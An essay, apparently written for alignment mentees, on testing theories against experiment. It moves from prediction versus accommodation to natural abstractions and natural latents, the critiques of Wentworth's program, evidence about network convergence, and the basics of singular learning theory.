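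That means first testing the estimator on a case with a known answer. The mentee can write a code by hand that contains four of the features and none of the others, then check whether the linear formula gives those four scores near 1 and the others scores near 0. Researchers in singular learning theory similarly check their estimates of the local learning coefficient on models where mathematicians have worked out the true value.

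Astronomers faced a dispute about an instrument after two expeditions measured how far the sun bent starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. Relativity implied 1.75 arcseconds. Each expedition produced a result that supported relativity, but a third result seemed to contradict it, and physicists discarded that one on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks they were right, while the philosopher Hudson finds historical evidence that the damage was open to question. Testing the instrument on stars with known positions before anyone saw the eclipse plates would have left less to argue about.

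If the estimator works, the mentee checks the regime. They check whether the error stopped falling before training ended, whether the network's internal activity moved away from its random starting point (in a lazy network it barely does), and whether the gap changes when the network is twice as wide. If a theory is about large, fully trained, feature-learning networks, a failure outside those conditions need not refute it, provided its author stated them beforehand.

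The derivation comes next, and a tiny case is often enough to expose an error in it. One such case has two tiles, one widespread feature, one local feature and a code with room for one number. Each feature has a variance of 1 and shifts two pixels by its own value. The widespread feature shifts one pixel in each tile, the local feature shifts two pixels in the same tile, and they have no pixels in common. A network that keeps one feature gets the other feature's two pixels wrong, so its total average squared error is 2 whichever feature it keeps. The best compression does not favor either feature, so the theory never implied the prediction. The mentee had assumed that a feature with more traces would be more worth keeping.

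The same calculation suggests a repair, which is to hide one of the two tiles at random during training and have the network rebuild both. Either tile reveals the widespread feature, so a network that keeps that feature still has an error of 2. The local feature is hidden half the time, so a network that keeps it has an average error of 3. The mentee can then predict a large gap in networks trained with hidden tiles and none in the others.

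Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, offered a way to judge such repairs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that scientists protect the hard core of a research programme by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. He considered this legitimate as long as each new version predicts some new fact, and better still if experiments confirm a few of those facts. The hidden-tile repair meets the first condition. Had the mentee replied that these networks were too simple to form real concepts, the theory would have survived without predicting anything new. Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. Some substances gained weight as they burned, so defenders of the theory made a notorious repair by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight, which fitted nothing else they knew about matter.

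Lakatos's test gives a mentee no rule for when to give up, because he judged research programmes against their rivals over the long run and a mentee has only a summer. The test also doesn't measure how a repair weakens a claim. The new claim covers only networks trained to fill gaps, whereas the mentee began with learning systems in general. There is also now a competing explanation, that networks keep whatever their training task rewards, though the two may turn out to be the same.

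The mentee should conclude that the theory is probably wrong only when the first three checks find nothing. This order is risky because people who look for faults only after failures will explain away many failed predictions and keep every lucky success. The mentee should therefore check the estimator and the derivation before the experiment, when nobody knows whether an error would favor the theory, and apply the remaining checks to successes as well.

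### Evidence the theorist already had

Accommodation is designing a theory to fit evidence already in hand, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether it supports a theory less than prediction does. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) describe an imaginary scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it and then publicly "predicts" the same evidence. Most people feel that she has overstated the support for her theory, which would make no sense if accommodation supported a theory as strongly as prediction.

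Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the difference to overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They imagine Penny, who builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie, who has all the data before she starts. If nobody can inspect the theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. If both theories can be inspected, a statistical score can be used to judge them directly. Their score is the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. A model with three extra parameters has to raise that logarithm by more than three to score higher. Once Annie's theory has a good score, it no longer matters that she saw the data first.

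This argument is more helpful for fitting curves than for assessing frameworks. Douglas and Magnus point out that it concerns the step from raw data to a pattern, such as the true relation behind a scatter of points. A theorist of agency has to get from patterns to a theory that explains them, and usually has no parameters to count. A mentor can therefore rarely follow Hitchcock and Sober's recommendation to judge a theory's quality by a score.

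A mentor may instead learn something about the mentee from advance predictions. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and then predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person correctly predicts all 99 in advance and also predicts heads for the hundredth. We would trust the second person, because they must have some reliable method. By the same reasoning, a run of specific, correct predictions is evidence that a mentee theorises well, although few mentees will make more than one or two in a summer.

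Other philosophers deny that the timing has any value of its own. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the "peculiar virtue of prediction" was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason provides the extra support. Colin Howson gave a simple case in which accommodation works. If someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 620 are black, the hypothesis that about 62 per cent of the tickets are black comes from the data, and the data strongly support it.

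General relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit is a famous and strong retrodiction. Astronomers had known for decades about a small shift in the orbit that Newton's theory did not explain, and general relativity gave the right amount. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that philosophers often count this as a prediction because the orbit seems to have played no part in how Einstein built the theory. On this view, evidence counts as predicted if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, regardless of when it was discovered.

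John Worrall's version is the most useful for a mentor because it doesn't depend on what the theorist was thinking. He asks whether anyone would need the evidence to set an adjustable part of the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, those bands support that wavelength, but they do little to show that light is a wave, because physicists used them to calculate the wavelength. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern in a different experiment, that result also supports the wave theory.

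One retrodiction about neural networks passes Worrall's test. Training a network is like descending a landscape in steps, where height is the training error. Sharpness is the steepest curvature of the landscape around the network. When each step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Jeremy Cohen, one of Simon's co-authors, and his colleagues established this by experiment in 2021, but the number 2 comes from much older mathematics. In a simple valley with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the network overshoots by more each time once λ exceeds 2/η. This limit is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 for a learning rate of 0.02.

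The match is about as strong as a prediction made in advance as evidence that this instability governs training, because nobody chose the 2 to fit the networks and anyone can change the learning rate and watch the plateau move. However, the old calculation assumes a perfectly regular valley and implies that training should diverge, so theorists still had to explain why real networks hover at the limit.

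Retrodiction has one advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that scientists have a motive to manipulate data to confirm a theory they have already announced, but not if they built the theory to fit the data. Machine learning researchers may be tempted by something milder than fraud, such as retraining a network until the predicted gap appears. A mentor can therefore accept a retrodiction as full evidence if the mentee can show that they didn't use the result to choose any of the theory's definitions, constants or thresholds. Early frameworks have many loose definitions, so few mentees will be able to show this, and most will find it simpler to predict something new.

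### A standard from the theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By predictive they mean that simple, repeatable measurements should support its claims, and that experiments should unambiguously verify every major development. They advise newcomers to run experiments often and to try to include some in every paper.

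This is stricter than anything the alignment mentors ask for. A mentee may meet their requirement by predicting which of two numbers will be larger, but Simon and colleagues want the numbers themselves, calculated from first principles. Their hardest example is scaling laws, the regular curves that describe how a network's error falls as it gets more data, parameters or computing power. Researchers fit the exponents of these curves to experiments. According to the paper, a decisive test of any explanation is whether it can predict the exponents in advance. No framework can yet do so reliably in realistic settings, so an alignment mentor who held mentees to this standard would be asking for more than specialists have achieved.

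The seventh quality, humility, conflicts with a habit of alignment research. Simon and colleagues want a theory to state where it stops applying, and they expect theirs to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. Alignment theorists usually start with such cases. A failure in a toy model would therefore count little against learning mechanics, which is about large, realistic networks. It would count against a framework that claims to cover all learning systems, and the framework's author should either accept the failure or say which systems it covers.

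Learning mechanics also already has simple empirical laws to start from, including the scaling curves and the plateau in sharpness. Alignment theorists mostly start from a theoretical idea, such as a definition of an agent or a concept, and have to work out for themselves what to measure. Simon told Imbue, an AI company that supports his research, that chemists found simple laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before anyone explained them with molecules, and that it would have been much harder to guess the theory of molecules first and derive the idea of pressure from it.

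They also cannot simply borrow the measurements used in learning mechanics, which are mostly coarse averages such as error and curvature. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that functions with a human meaning are hard to describe mathematically, and invite sceptics to write a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about categories like these, so its theorists had to define a concept mathematically before they could predict anything about one.

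## Natural abstractions: from theorems about information to tests on image networks

A spinning gear contains many atoms, but an engineer who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle and speed. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that short summaries like this exist for most physical systems, that they are roughly the concepts people use, and that many other learning systems will come to use them too. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth described it as an empirical claim and set aside at least six months to build the tools for testing it. He hoped to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them out in a standard form.

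Wentworth had three kinds of experiment in mind. One would simulate a physical system in detail and measure how much information about one part is relevant to distant parts. Another would check whether that information matches concepts people recognise. The third would train networks in a simulated world whose abstractions the experimenter already knew, then look for those abstractions inside the networks. The first two involved sums over so many variables that no computer could do them directly, so he first looked for a practical algorithm to calculate abstractions another way. His first attempt, which used linear approximations, didn't work. He developed the later theorems partly to find a better algorithm.

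### Two claims under one name

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, distinguish two parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis that people sometimes confuse. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that abstractions are functions of information that appears in many parts of a system at once. For example, an observer can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, by averaging the motion of the atoms there and allowing for the distance to the axle. The observer can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

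Either claim could be true without the other. Two networks might share concepts only because they have similar designs and were trained on the same photographs. Or redundancy might be the right definition of an abstraction even if networks learn other things. A mentee therefore has to decide which claim to test. Matching dog detectors in two networks would support universality, whereas the experiment with widespread and local features in the previous section tested redundancy.

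Chan and colleagues divide the two claims further, and one of the smaller claims is that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A system could track a gear's speed, its temperature, or an arbitrary mixture such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. All of these are redundant, because any patch of the gear reveals them. The hypothesis requires a roughly discrete set because systems that tracked different mixtures would have no shared list of concepts. In 2023 no theorem implied that natural abstractions form such a set, or that different systems learn the same ones.

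### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is about any chain in which each link depends only on the one before it, as in the children's game of telephone, where players whisper a message along a line. A link can't contain more information about the start of the chain than the previous link did. Since the amount of information also can't fall below zero, the losses must eventually become negligible. Far enough along, whatever information remains must pass from link to link almost perfectly.

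Suppose the message is yes or no, and each player has a 10 per cent chance of passing on the opposite. After *n* whispers, the message is right with probability ½(1 + 0.8ⁿ), which is 76 per cent after three whispers, 55 per cent after ten and less than 51 per cent after twenty. If the players also pass along a coloured card, only its colour reaches the end of a long line. The total energy of a gas in a sealed box is like the card's colour, because collisions scramble the details of the molecules' motion but leave the total unchanged.

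Wentworth liked this result because it suggested a practical way to look for abstractions. A researcher could search for quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of a system, instead of summing over all its details. Chan and colleagues, who wrote out the first full proof, thought the theorem was much narrower than Wentworth's enthusiasm suggested.

### Natural latents and a biased coin

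A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** To someone who knows the variable, neither of two observations reveals anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out the variable, at least approximately.

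Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a gambler who doesn't know the bias tosses it in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch has 610 heads, the gambler will expect about 610 in the second. A gambler who knew the bias would expect 600 whatever happened in the first batch, so the bias mediates between the batches. It is also redundant, because either batch gives a good estimate of it. The standard error of an estimate from *n* tosses is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*), or about 0.0155 for 1,000 tosses.

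With only ten tosses in each batch, the standard error rises to about 0.155, and four heads or eight would be unremarkable. The bias still mediates perfectly, but neither batch is enough to work it out, so it is no longer close to a natural latent. Two batches of 1,000 will almost certainly both have more heads than tails, whereas two batches of ten have only a 47 per cent chance of agreeing on whether heads, tails or neither is ahead.

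The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Two observations are independent given the mediator, so it must contain all the information they share. Each observation determines the redundant variable, so that variable is part of what they share, and the mediator must determine it too. In the example, knowing the bias is 0.6 is enough to say which side will be ahead in a batch of 1,000.

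Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them in completely different ways. Both explanations must account for everything the observations have in common, so both are mediators. If Alice's explanation is also redundant, Bob's explanation must determine hers, and she can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how he thinks.

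No other kind of explanation gives Alice that guarantee. Bob might use the first observation as his explanation, which counts as a mediator because someone who already knows the first observation can't learn more about it from the second. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in that case, she must be able to work it out from the first observation alone. Bob might instead use the second observation, so she must also be able to work it out from that one alone. These two requirements together are redundancy.

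Interesting natural latents are usually approximate. The theorems allow for this, and the error in the conclusion is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after learning Bob's.

### What this implies for two networks

In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob models the same numbers with a large neural network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, that activity must encode the die's bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can also estimate the activity from either hundred alone, the bias must also encode the activity.

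Suppose two networks, A and B, learn to generate photographs from the same collection and learn the same probabilities for pictures. The same reasoning applies to two patches of a picture that are some distance apart, each large enough to be more like 1,000 tosses than ten. If a variable inside A, perhaps the colour of the light, is a natural latent for these patches, then any set of variables inside B that mediates between the patches must determine A's variable. If B's set is also redundant, A's variable must determine B's set. A mentee could predict that one decoder will be able to calculate A's variable from B's set on new photographs, and that another will be able to calculate B's set from A's variable.

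This prediction is weaker than it looks because the complete internal state of a generator fixes every pixel. That state therefore mediates between any two patches and determines anything that can be calculated from the picture. Even an untrained network would pass if its activity preserved the whole picture. To make the prediction risky, the mentee has to find a small set of variables in B, choose it because it mediates and not because it matches A, and compare it with random sets of the same size. The theorem describes what follows if training produces such a set, but it doesn't imply that training will.

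### Where the derivation breaks

Even when one variable determines another, calculating the second from the first may be infeasible. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling a message that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent under the theorem.

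Training probably won't encrypt a network's concepts, but a milder version of the problem arises with any decoder. A linear decoder can miss information that is present, while a powerful one may compute something that network B never did. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, but the choice matters a great deal for alignment, where the hope is that people will be able to read an AI system's concepts easily.

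The results also depend on how the theorist divides the system into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of some point. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could also describe the same pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

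Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred division because things mostly affect their neighbours, so it would make no sense to use, for example, variables that mix five distant regions of space. One of the critics answered that a centre of mass mixes distant particles too, and physicists use it routinely. The 2025 paper made the division an explicit assumption by having Alice and Bob agree on how to split what they observe. For photographs, the obvious choice is patches of pixels, but the mentee has to list it as a bridging assumption and check whether other patches give the same answer.

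Another gap was that the Telephone Theorem concerns what survives over an infinite distance, while almost everything people care about disappears long before that. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise at the distance of the next galaxy. In the whispering game, a message that is 76 per cent reliable after three whispers is still useful, although under the theorem it counts as information that will be lost. Wentworth agreed with this objection and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The natural latent theorems improve on this because they apply to two finite observations and allow for error. The mentee still has to measure how large that error is for patches of real photographs.

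### Wentworth's tests on networks

In *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), Wentworth published a prediction before testing it. A pragmascope would be a device that displays the "things" a network has learned to recognise. As a first step, he proposed training two networks with different designs on the same data until both fitted it perfectly. Many parameter settings then fit the data equally well, and they form a ridge in the landscape of possible settings. Some directions off the ridge are much steeper than others, and Wentworth treated the steepest ones as a record of what the network had learned.

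The experiment would find the small change to the training data that moves the first network along one of its steep directions, then calculate how the same change would move the second. Wentworth predicted that the second network would also move along one of its own steep directions.

One reader suggested that the networks' steep directions might correspond merely because both networks fit the data perfectly and so behave in nearly the same way. The reader proposed using networks that fit imperfectly, where a match would be more surprising. Another reader expected the experiment to fail. If every training picture has a white background, a network can use an arbitrary combination of background pixels to set its average output, and nothing would make two networks use the same combination.

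Wentworth tried the idea on a simple classifier of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The experiment didn't properly test either explanation, because a handful of images that the network had misclassified, or barely classified correctly, dominated all the effects. He concluded that the phenomenon he had predicted "just wasn't super relevant".

A short calculation suggests why this happened. With the loss function most classifiers use, an image's contribution to the steepness is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) in the two-class case, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. This is 0.25 for a borderline image and about 0.001 for one the network gets right with 99.9 per cent confidence, so one doubtful image counts as much as 250 easy ones. The steep directions therefore mostly describe the network's few difficult cases, whereas Wentworth had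 assumed they would describe its concepts. A mentee who wrote out this bridging assumption might have found the problem on paper. A reader suggested weighting the images more evenly, but Wentworth had spent little time on that before moving to another kind of network.

His next experiment used small digit generators, which turn a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a picture of a digit. A generator's Jacobian matrix describes how each pixel responds to a small change in each of those numbers. Its large singular values correspond to changes the generator can easily make to the picture, such as slanting the digit, and values near zero to changes it can't make. Wentworth took two generators trained on the same data, found latent vectors for which both produced about the same picture, and found that the changes available to each roughly agreed.

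Wentworth also looked at separate patches of one picture. Under a rough local version of the hypothesis, patches that don't touch should depend strongly on the same few directions in the latent vector and otherwise have little in common. He reported that this prediction was "basically correct".

He acknowledged that this was "rough heuristic testing" and that he had not carefully derived the predictions from the framework. One possible derivation starts with a small random change *z* to the latent vector, with independent entries of equal variance. The two patches change by *J*₁*z* and *J*₂*z*, where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the rows of the Jacobian for each patch. The covariance between these changes is proportional to *J*₁*J*₂ᵀ. If a few directions mediate between the patches, removing those directions from *z* should bring the covariance close to zero. If they are also redundant, each should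 have a large effect on both patches. A mentee could fix the number of directions in advance and run the same test on an untrained generator, in which many directions would usually each have a small effect on both patches.

Without such a comparison, the results are mild evidence. Two good generators of the same digits must both be able to slant and thicken them, so they would agree about the available changes even if they worked completely differently inside. Wentworth said the experiment revealed little about the internals of networks. The finding about patches is more interesting because it directly concerns mediation and redundancy, but he gave no scores. Also, a digit is only one or two pen strokes, so its distant parts are bound to vary together.

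### The complaint about missing experiments

Chan and colleagues published their critique in March 2023, almost two years after Wentworth announced his project. They found no major experiments, although in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running some soon. They doubted that the theory was much closer to such tests than it had been at the start, and thought that researchers who simply looked inside networks were already making progress on universality.

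They also thought he overstated how much was proved. In *The Pragmascope Idea*, he called the core theory "80% nailed down". Elsewhere he said it was "basically proven" that a short summary can represent the information relevant far away, but none of the theorems addressed the summary's length. The proof of another result he had hoped to use turned out to be faulty, and he told the critics there was an 80 per cent chance that the result itself was false.

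Wentworth wrote in one post that he would ignore some technicalities, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". The critics accepted that a theorist may leave formal proofs and experiments to others, but said this works only if there are others to do them. The critics produced the first full formalisation of the Telephone Theorem about a year and a half after it became public. Wentworth put an experimentalist and a writer in each of his 2022 training teams, but too few of either worked on his own agenda.

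Wentworth conceded that "basically proven" had been too strong. He said he worked informally because he was trying to find the right answers quickly, not to make his work easy to defend. He expected the final theory to deal with finite approximations, so he saw little point in polishing proofs about infinite systems that he would have to replace. He ran experiments when he thought they would teach him something, and said he already had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not necessarily in a form that others could follow. He hadn't settled the details where it was hardest to know what an experiment was measuring.

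This is a reasonable way for one researcher to work, but it gives everyone else little basis for judging the work. A written prediction is useful partly because other people can check it, and newcomers particularly needed something to check. One of the three critics later explained that many junior researchers had been excited about natural abstractions, and that some were too optimistic about the agenda's progress.

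Leon Lang contributed to this work in MATS's winter 2022 cohort, formally proving one of the theorems and writing most of the mathematical exposition. The project included no measurements of networks, but it established which claims had a proof, which had only a sketch and which had neither. A mentee can therefore make a theory much more rigorous by writing out its proofs, though doing so could not have revealed that a few unusual digits would dominate the steep directions of a classifier.

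### An image editor and a change of direction

In late 2023, after natural latents had solved most of the problem with approximation, Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn the theory into a product. They wanted an image editor that would find natural latents inside an existing image generator and let people adjust them. If the theory was right, each adjustment would change something a person recognises, and users would quickly notice if it didn't. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, expecting even a failure to be informative.

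After three or four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". Every step was a crude approximation, so any of them could have caused the failure. Wentworth also said that the results were about as good as those from the small digit generators, and that his standards had risen. He now wanted a control that moved one person's head, whereas before he had been satisfied if anything in the picture moved naturally.

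After this, the pair did several smaller theoretical projects, spent a few weeks on fluid mechanics, and by the end of 2024 were working with an image generator again. Wentworth prefers images to text because words are already human abstractions, so a network trained on them doesn't have to find objects in raw data. Other researchers objected that text works just as well for studying how networks represent things in general. Wentworth has the better argument when the goal is to test natural abstractions, since a language model might have the concept of a dog only because people gave it the word.

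In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, published at the end of that year, Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold but said they were no longer his main focus. He now divides the problem in two. The "territory-first" approach is to look for properties of physical systems that make particular summaries useful to any observer. The "mind-first" approach is to train networks with different designs on different data, look for regularities in how they represent the world, and use those to infer what the abstractions are. He says he understands the second approach less well, and that singular learning theory, or something like it, is probably a necessary foundation for it.

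The update confirms that one of the 2023 objections still stands. According to Wentworth, natural latents explain a lot about which information has to pass from one part of a system to another, but much less about how to represent it. A mentee needs to know about the representation to predict what a decoder will find inside a network. In 2022 Wentworth called it a potential red flag that theory was advancing faster than expected while practice lagged, because this could mean that the theory was losing touch with reality. He wasn't worried yet, since the gap was small. By the end of 2025 the theorems were much better, but the digit generators were still the most encouraging direct test he had described in any detail.

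### Whether networks converge, and why

Other researchers have collected much more evidence about universality than Wentworth has. Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence available in 2023. In support of universality, different image networks often develop similar circuits and highly correlated neurons, and learn to classify images in a similar order. Language models of many sizes also develop parts that continue a repeated pattern in much the same way. As evidence against universality, a 2014 comparison found that some features appeared in one network and not in others. A 2019 study trained the language model BERT several times and found that the copies generalised differently on later tasks. In a 2023 study of small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and the same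 order of training data.

Wentworth and Lorell add that researchers can merge two networks, or graft part of one onto another, and the result still works. They also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that sufficiently powerful networks will converge on the same statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Simon and colleagues noted, though, that how much convergence researchers find depends crucially on how they measure it.

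In February 2026, an Altair fellow trained in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics argued for a rival explanation that accounts for much of this evidence, which is that networks converge because they learn from the same human record. Photographers take pictures of things that interest people, and writers describe the same things. A vision model and a language model would then share a concept of a car because people photograph and discuss cars, whether or not every intelligent observer would have that concept. The fellow also suspected a selection effect, since researchers readily notice a familiar edge detector in several networks and may pay less attention to a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

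The fellow's argument was philosophical and included no new experiment. A reader responded with informal results that partly supported it. A network that could memorise its text reached 97 per cent accuracy in training, but nothing it learned transferred to new material. The same design, trained on too much text to memorise, reached only 43 per cent but formed concepts that it could apply to unfamiliar novels. Convergence may therefore depend on how much a network has to compress its data. Shuffling the text removed 95 per cent of the signal, so the network had learned something about sequence as well as surface statistics.

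Most published comparisons can't separate the two explanations, because the networks all learned from human photographs and text. A better test would train two networks on images of the same places, taken at random times by different instruments, such as an ordinary camera and a heat camera. If the networks still formed matching concepts, human choices about what to photograph could not be the reason.

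*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), by another participant in an agent foundations fellowship, attributes convergence to the learners themselves. In its example, two agents play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, which they can turn black or white. They observe the grid in the same way and differ only in their goals. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, while the other wants a white border around a black square. The first will probably develop the concepts of a top half and a bottom half, and the second those of an edge and a middle.

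A defender of the hypothesis replied that such a difference could count as evidence against it. The hypothesis predicts that systems with different goals and constraints will converge, so a failure to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify it. But the defender applied this test only to systems whose training rewards fairly general abilities and which actually acquire them. A narrow system may use only a few of the available abstractions, and a game on 36 pixels requires very little.

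A mentee can use this answer only if someone decides beforehand how general a system has to be. Otherwise, whenever two networks fail to match, a defender can say they weren't capable enough. The answer also suggests a test that works for weaker systems. Since natural abstractions should form a discrete set, small changes to an agent's goal should sometimes make it switch from one concept to another, but should not make its concepts blend smoothly.

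### A theory of a different kind of abstraction

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) use "abstraction" in a different sense in *How are linear representations learned?*. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average activity for red circles from its average activity for red squares gives a direction that represents shape. Doing the same for blue circles and squares gives a second direction. Their abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if the network represents shape along the same direction for both colours and 0 if the directions are at right angles.

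They worked out how this score changes during training in a network simple enough to solve exactly, one that is linear and has very symmetrical data. If *a* and *b* measure how far shape and colour are entangled in the inputs and in the training targets, the final score is

(1 − √(*ab*)) ÷ (1 + √(*ab*))

With *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.16, for instance, the score settles at 0.67. Earlier theories predicted a perfect score of 1 at the end of training, but the new formula gives 1 only when the inputs or the targets have no entanglement. Yang and colleagues had already seen the score of a real image network rise, fall and settle well below 1, and they built the theory partly to explain this, so the theory's agreement with that result is a retrodiction.

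The theory also implies that networks with larger initial weights will reach a lower peak score. When the targets are less entangled than the inputs, it implies that deeper networks will finish with a higher score and that the score will rise from layer to layer within a network. Yang and colleagues tested these three predictions on small ResNets, a common type of image network, using computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. They used 1,000 examples of each combination of shape and colour, with random sizes, orientations and backgrounds. The results, averaged over 20 random starting points, went in the predicted direction for all three predictions, although these networks violated the theory's main assumptions.

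Yang and colleagues then tested a prediction on much larger models. Networks apply a simple non-linear function between layers, and they proved that two common types of function can't increase a positive abstraction score and generally reduce it. They therefore expected that switching off such a function just before a measurement would raise the score. In Google's language model Gemma 4, the score rose for all 18 concepts they tested, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Classifiers based on the directions for these concepts became about one percentage point more accurate on average. Gemma uses a different function from the two in the proof, so the test also relied on the assumption that the result extends to similar functions.

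None of this is evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The score describes a single network, and the experimenters chose the concepts of shape and colour. Two networks could both score 1 for shape without their representations matching in any other way, and the theory doesn't involve redundancy across the parts of a picture. But the theory does have a formula that connects properties of the data to a measurable quantity inside a network, which natural latents still lack. A comparable theory for natural abstractions would start from how redundantly a picture displays its shape and colour, and predict which of these properties two separately trained networks will both learn to represent.

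## Singular learning theory: predicting how networks change during training

Wentworth thinks he may need singular learning theory (SLT) as a foundation. SLT has a clear advantage for a mentee who must derive a prediction, because its central theorem contains a number, the learning coefficient, that researchers can estimate in a trained network. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe defined this number in 2001, long before alignment researchers took an interest in it.

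### Why many settings give the same function

A very small network might multiply its input *x* by one weight, *w*₁, and then by a second, *w*₂, so that its output is *w*₁*w*₂*x*. If the right answer is always 6*x*, the weights 2 and 3 give it exactly, and so do 1 and 6, or 0.5 and 12. In larger networks, there are many ways to change the weights without changing the output. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change what a network computes, and if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights make no difference.

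Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, in which every setting of the parameters gives a different function and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Neural networks are *singular* models, which don't meet these conditions. The number of directions in which their weights can change without increasing the loss also varies from one setting to another. If the right answer for the small network is always zero, the perfect settings are those where at least one weight is zero, and they form a cross on a graph of *w*₁ against *w*₂. From a point on one arm, the weights can change only along that arm without causing any error, but from the centre they can change along either arm.

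SLT measures this freedom by how much room there is near a solution. If *x*² averages 1, the small network's mean squared error is *w*₁²*w*₂². Among weights between −1 and 1, which cover a square with an area of 4, those with an error below a small tolerance ε cover an area of

4√ε × (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

where log is the natural logarithm. An ordinary bowl, *w*₁² + *w*₂², leaves an area of only πε. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the area is about 0.22 for the cross and 0.0003 for the bowl. If the tolerance becomes a hundred times smaller, the bowl's area also shrinks a hundredfold, but the area around the cross shrinks only sevenfold.

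Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the learning coefficient λ by this rate of shrinking. For small tolerances, the area (or the volume, with more parameters) is roughly proportional to

ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(*m* − 1)

where *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity. A regular model with *d* parameters has λ = *d*/2 and *m* = 1, so the bowl has λ = 1. The cross has λ = ½ and *m* = 2, because its area depends on the square root of ε and on one power of the logarithm. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error has to be halved.

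### Watanabe's free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of these probabilities as data arrive. The free energy of a region of settings is a score that falls as the region's posterior probability rises. Watanabe proved that with *n* examples it is approximately

*F*ₙ ≈ *nL*ₙ + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*

Here *L*ₙ is the loss per example at the best setting in the region. The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the other two together penalise complexity. The formula omits terms that stay about the same size as the number of examples grows.

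With 10,000 examples, log *n* is 9.21 and log log *n* is 2.22. The complexity terms for the cross total ½ × 9.21 − 2.22, or about 2.4, compared with 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters. If the two models fitted the data equally well and their omitted terms were equal, the singular model would be about 900 times as probable as the regular one.

### Why a simpler solution can come first

Suppose a network has two possible solutions. One is simple and fairly accurate, while the other has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a learning coefficient that is higher by 5. With 1,000 examples, the second solution gains 10 points for accuracy but loses 5 × log 1,000, or about 35, for complexity, so the simple one is far more probable. With 10,000 examples, the gain is 100 and the cost only 46. Ignoring multiplicities and constants, the switch comes when

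*n* × (difference in loss) = (difference in λ) × log *n*

which is at about 4,200 examples. The change is also quick. At 3,700 examples the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and by 4,700 they are about 110 to 1 against it. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. If two solutions have the same loss, there is no trade-off, and *Patterning* (2026) relies on this case, in which the learning coefficient determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

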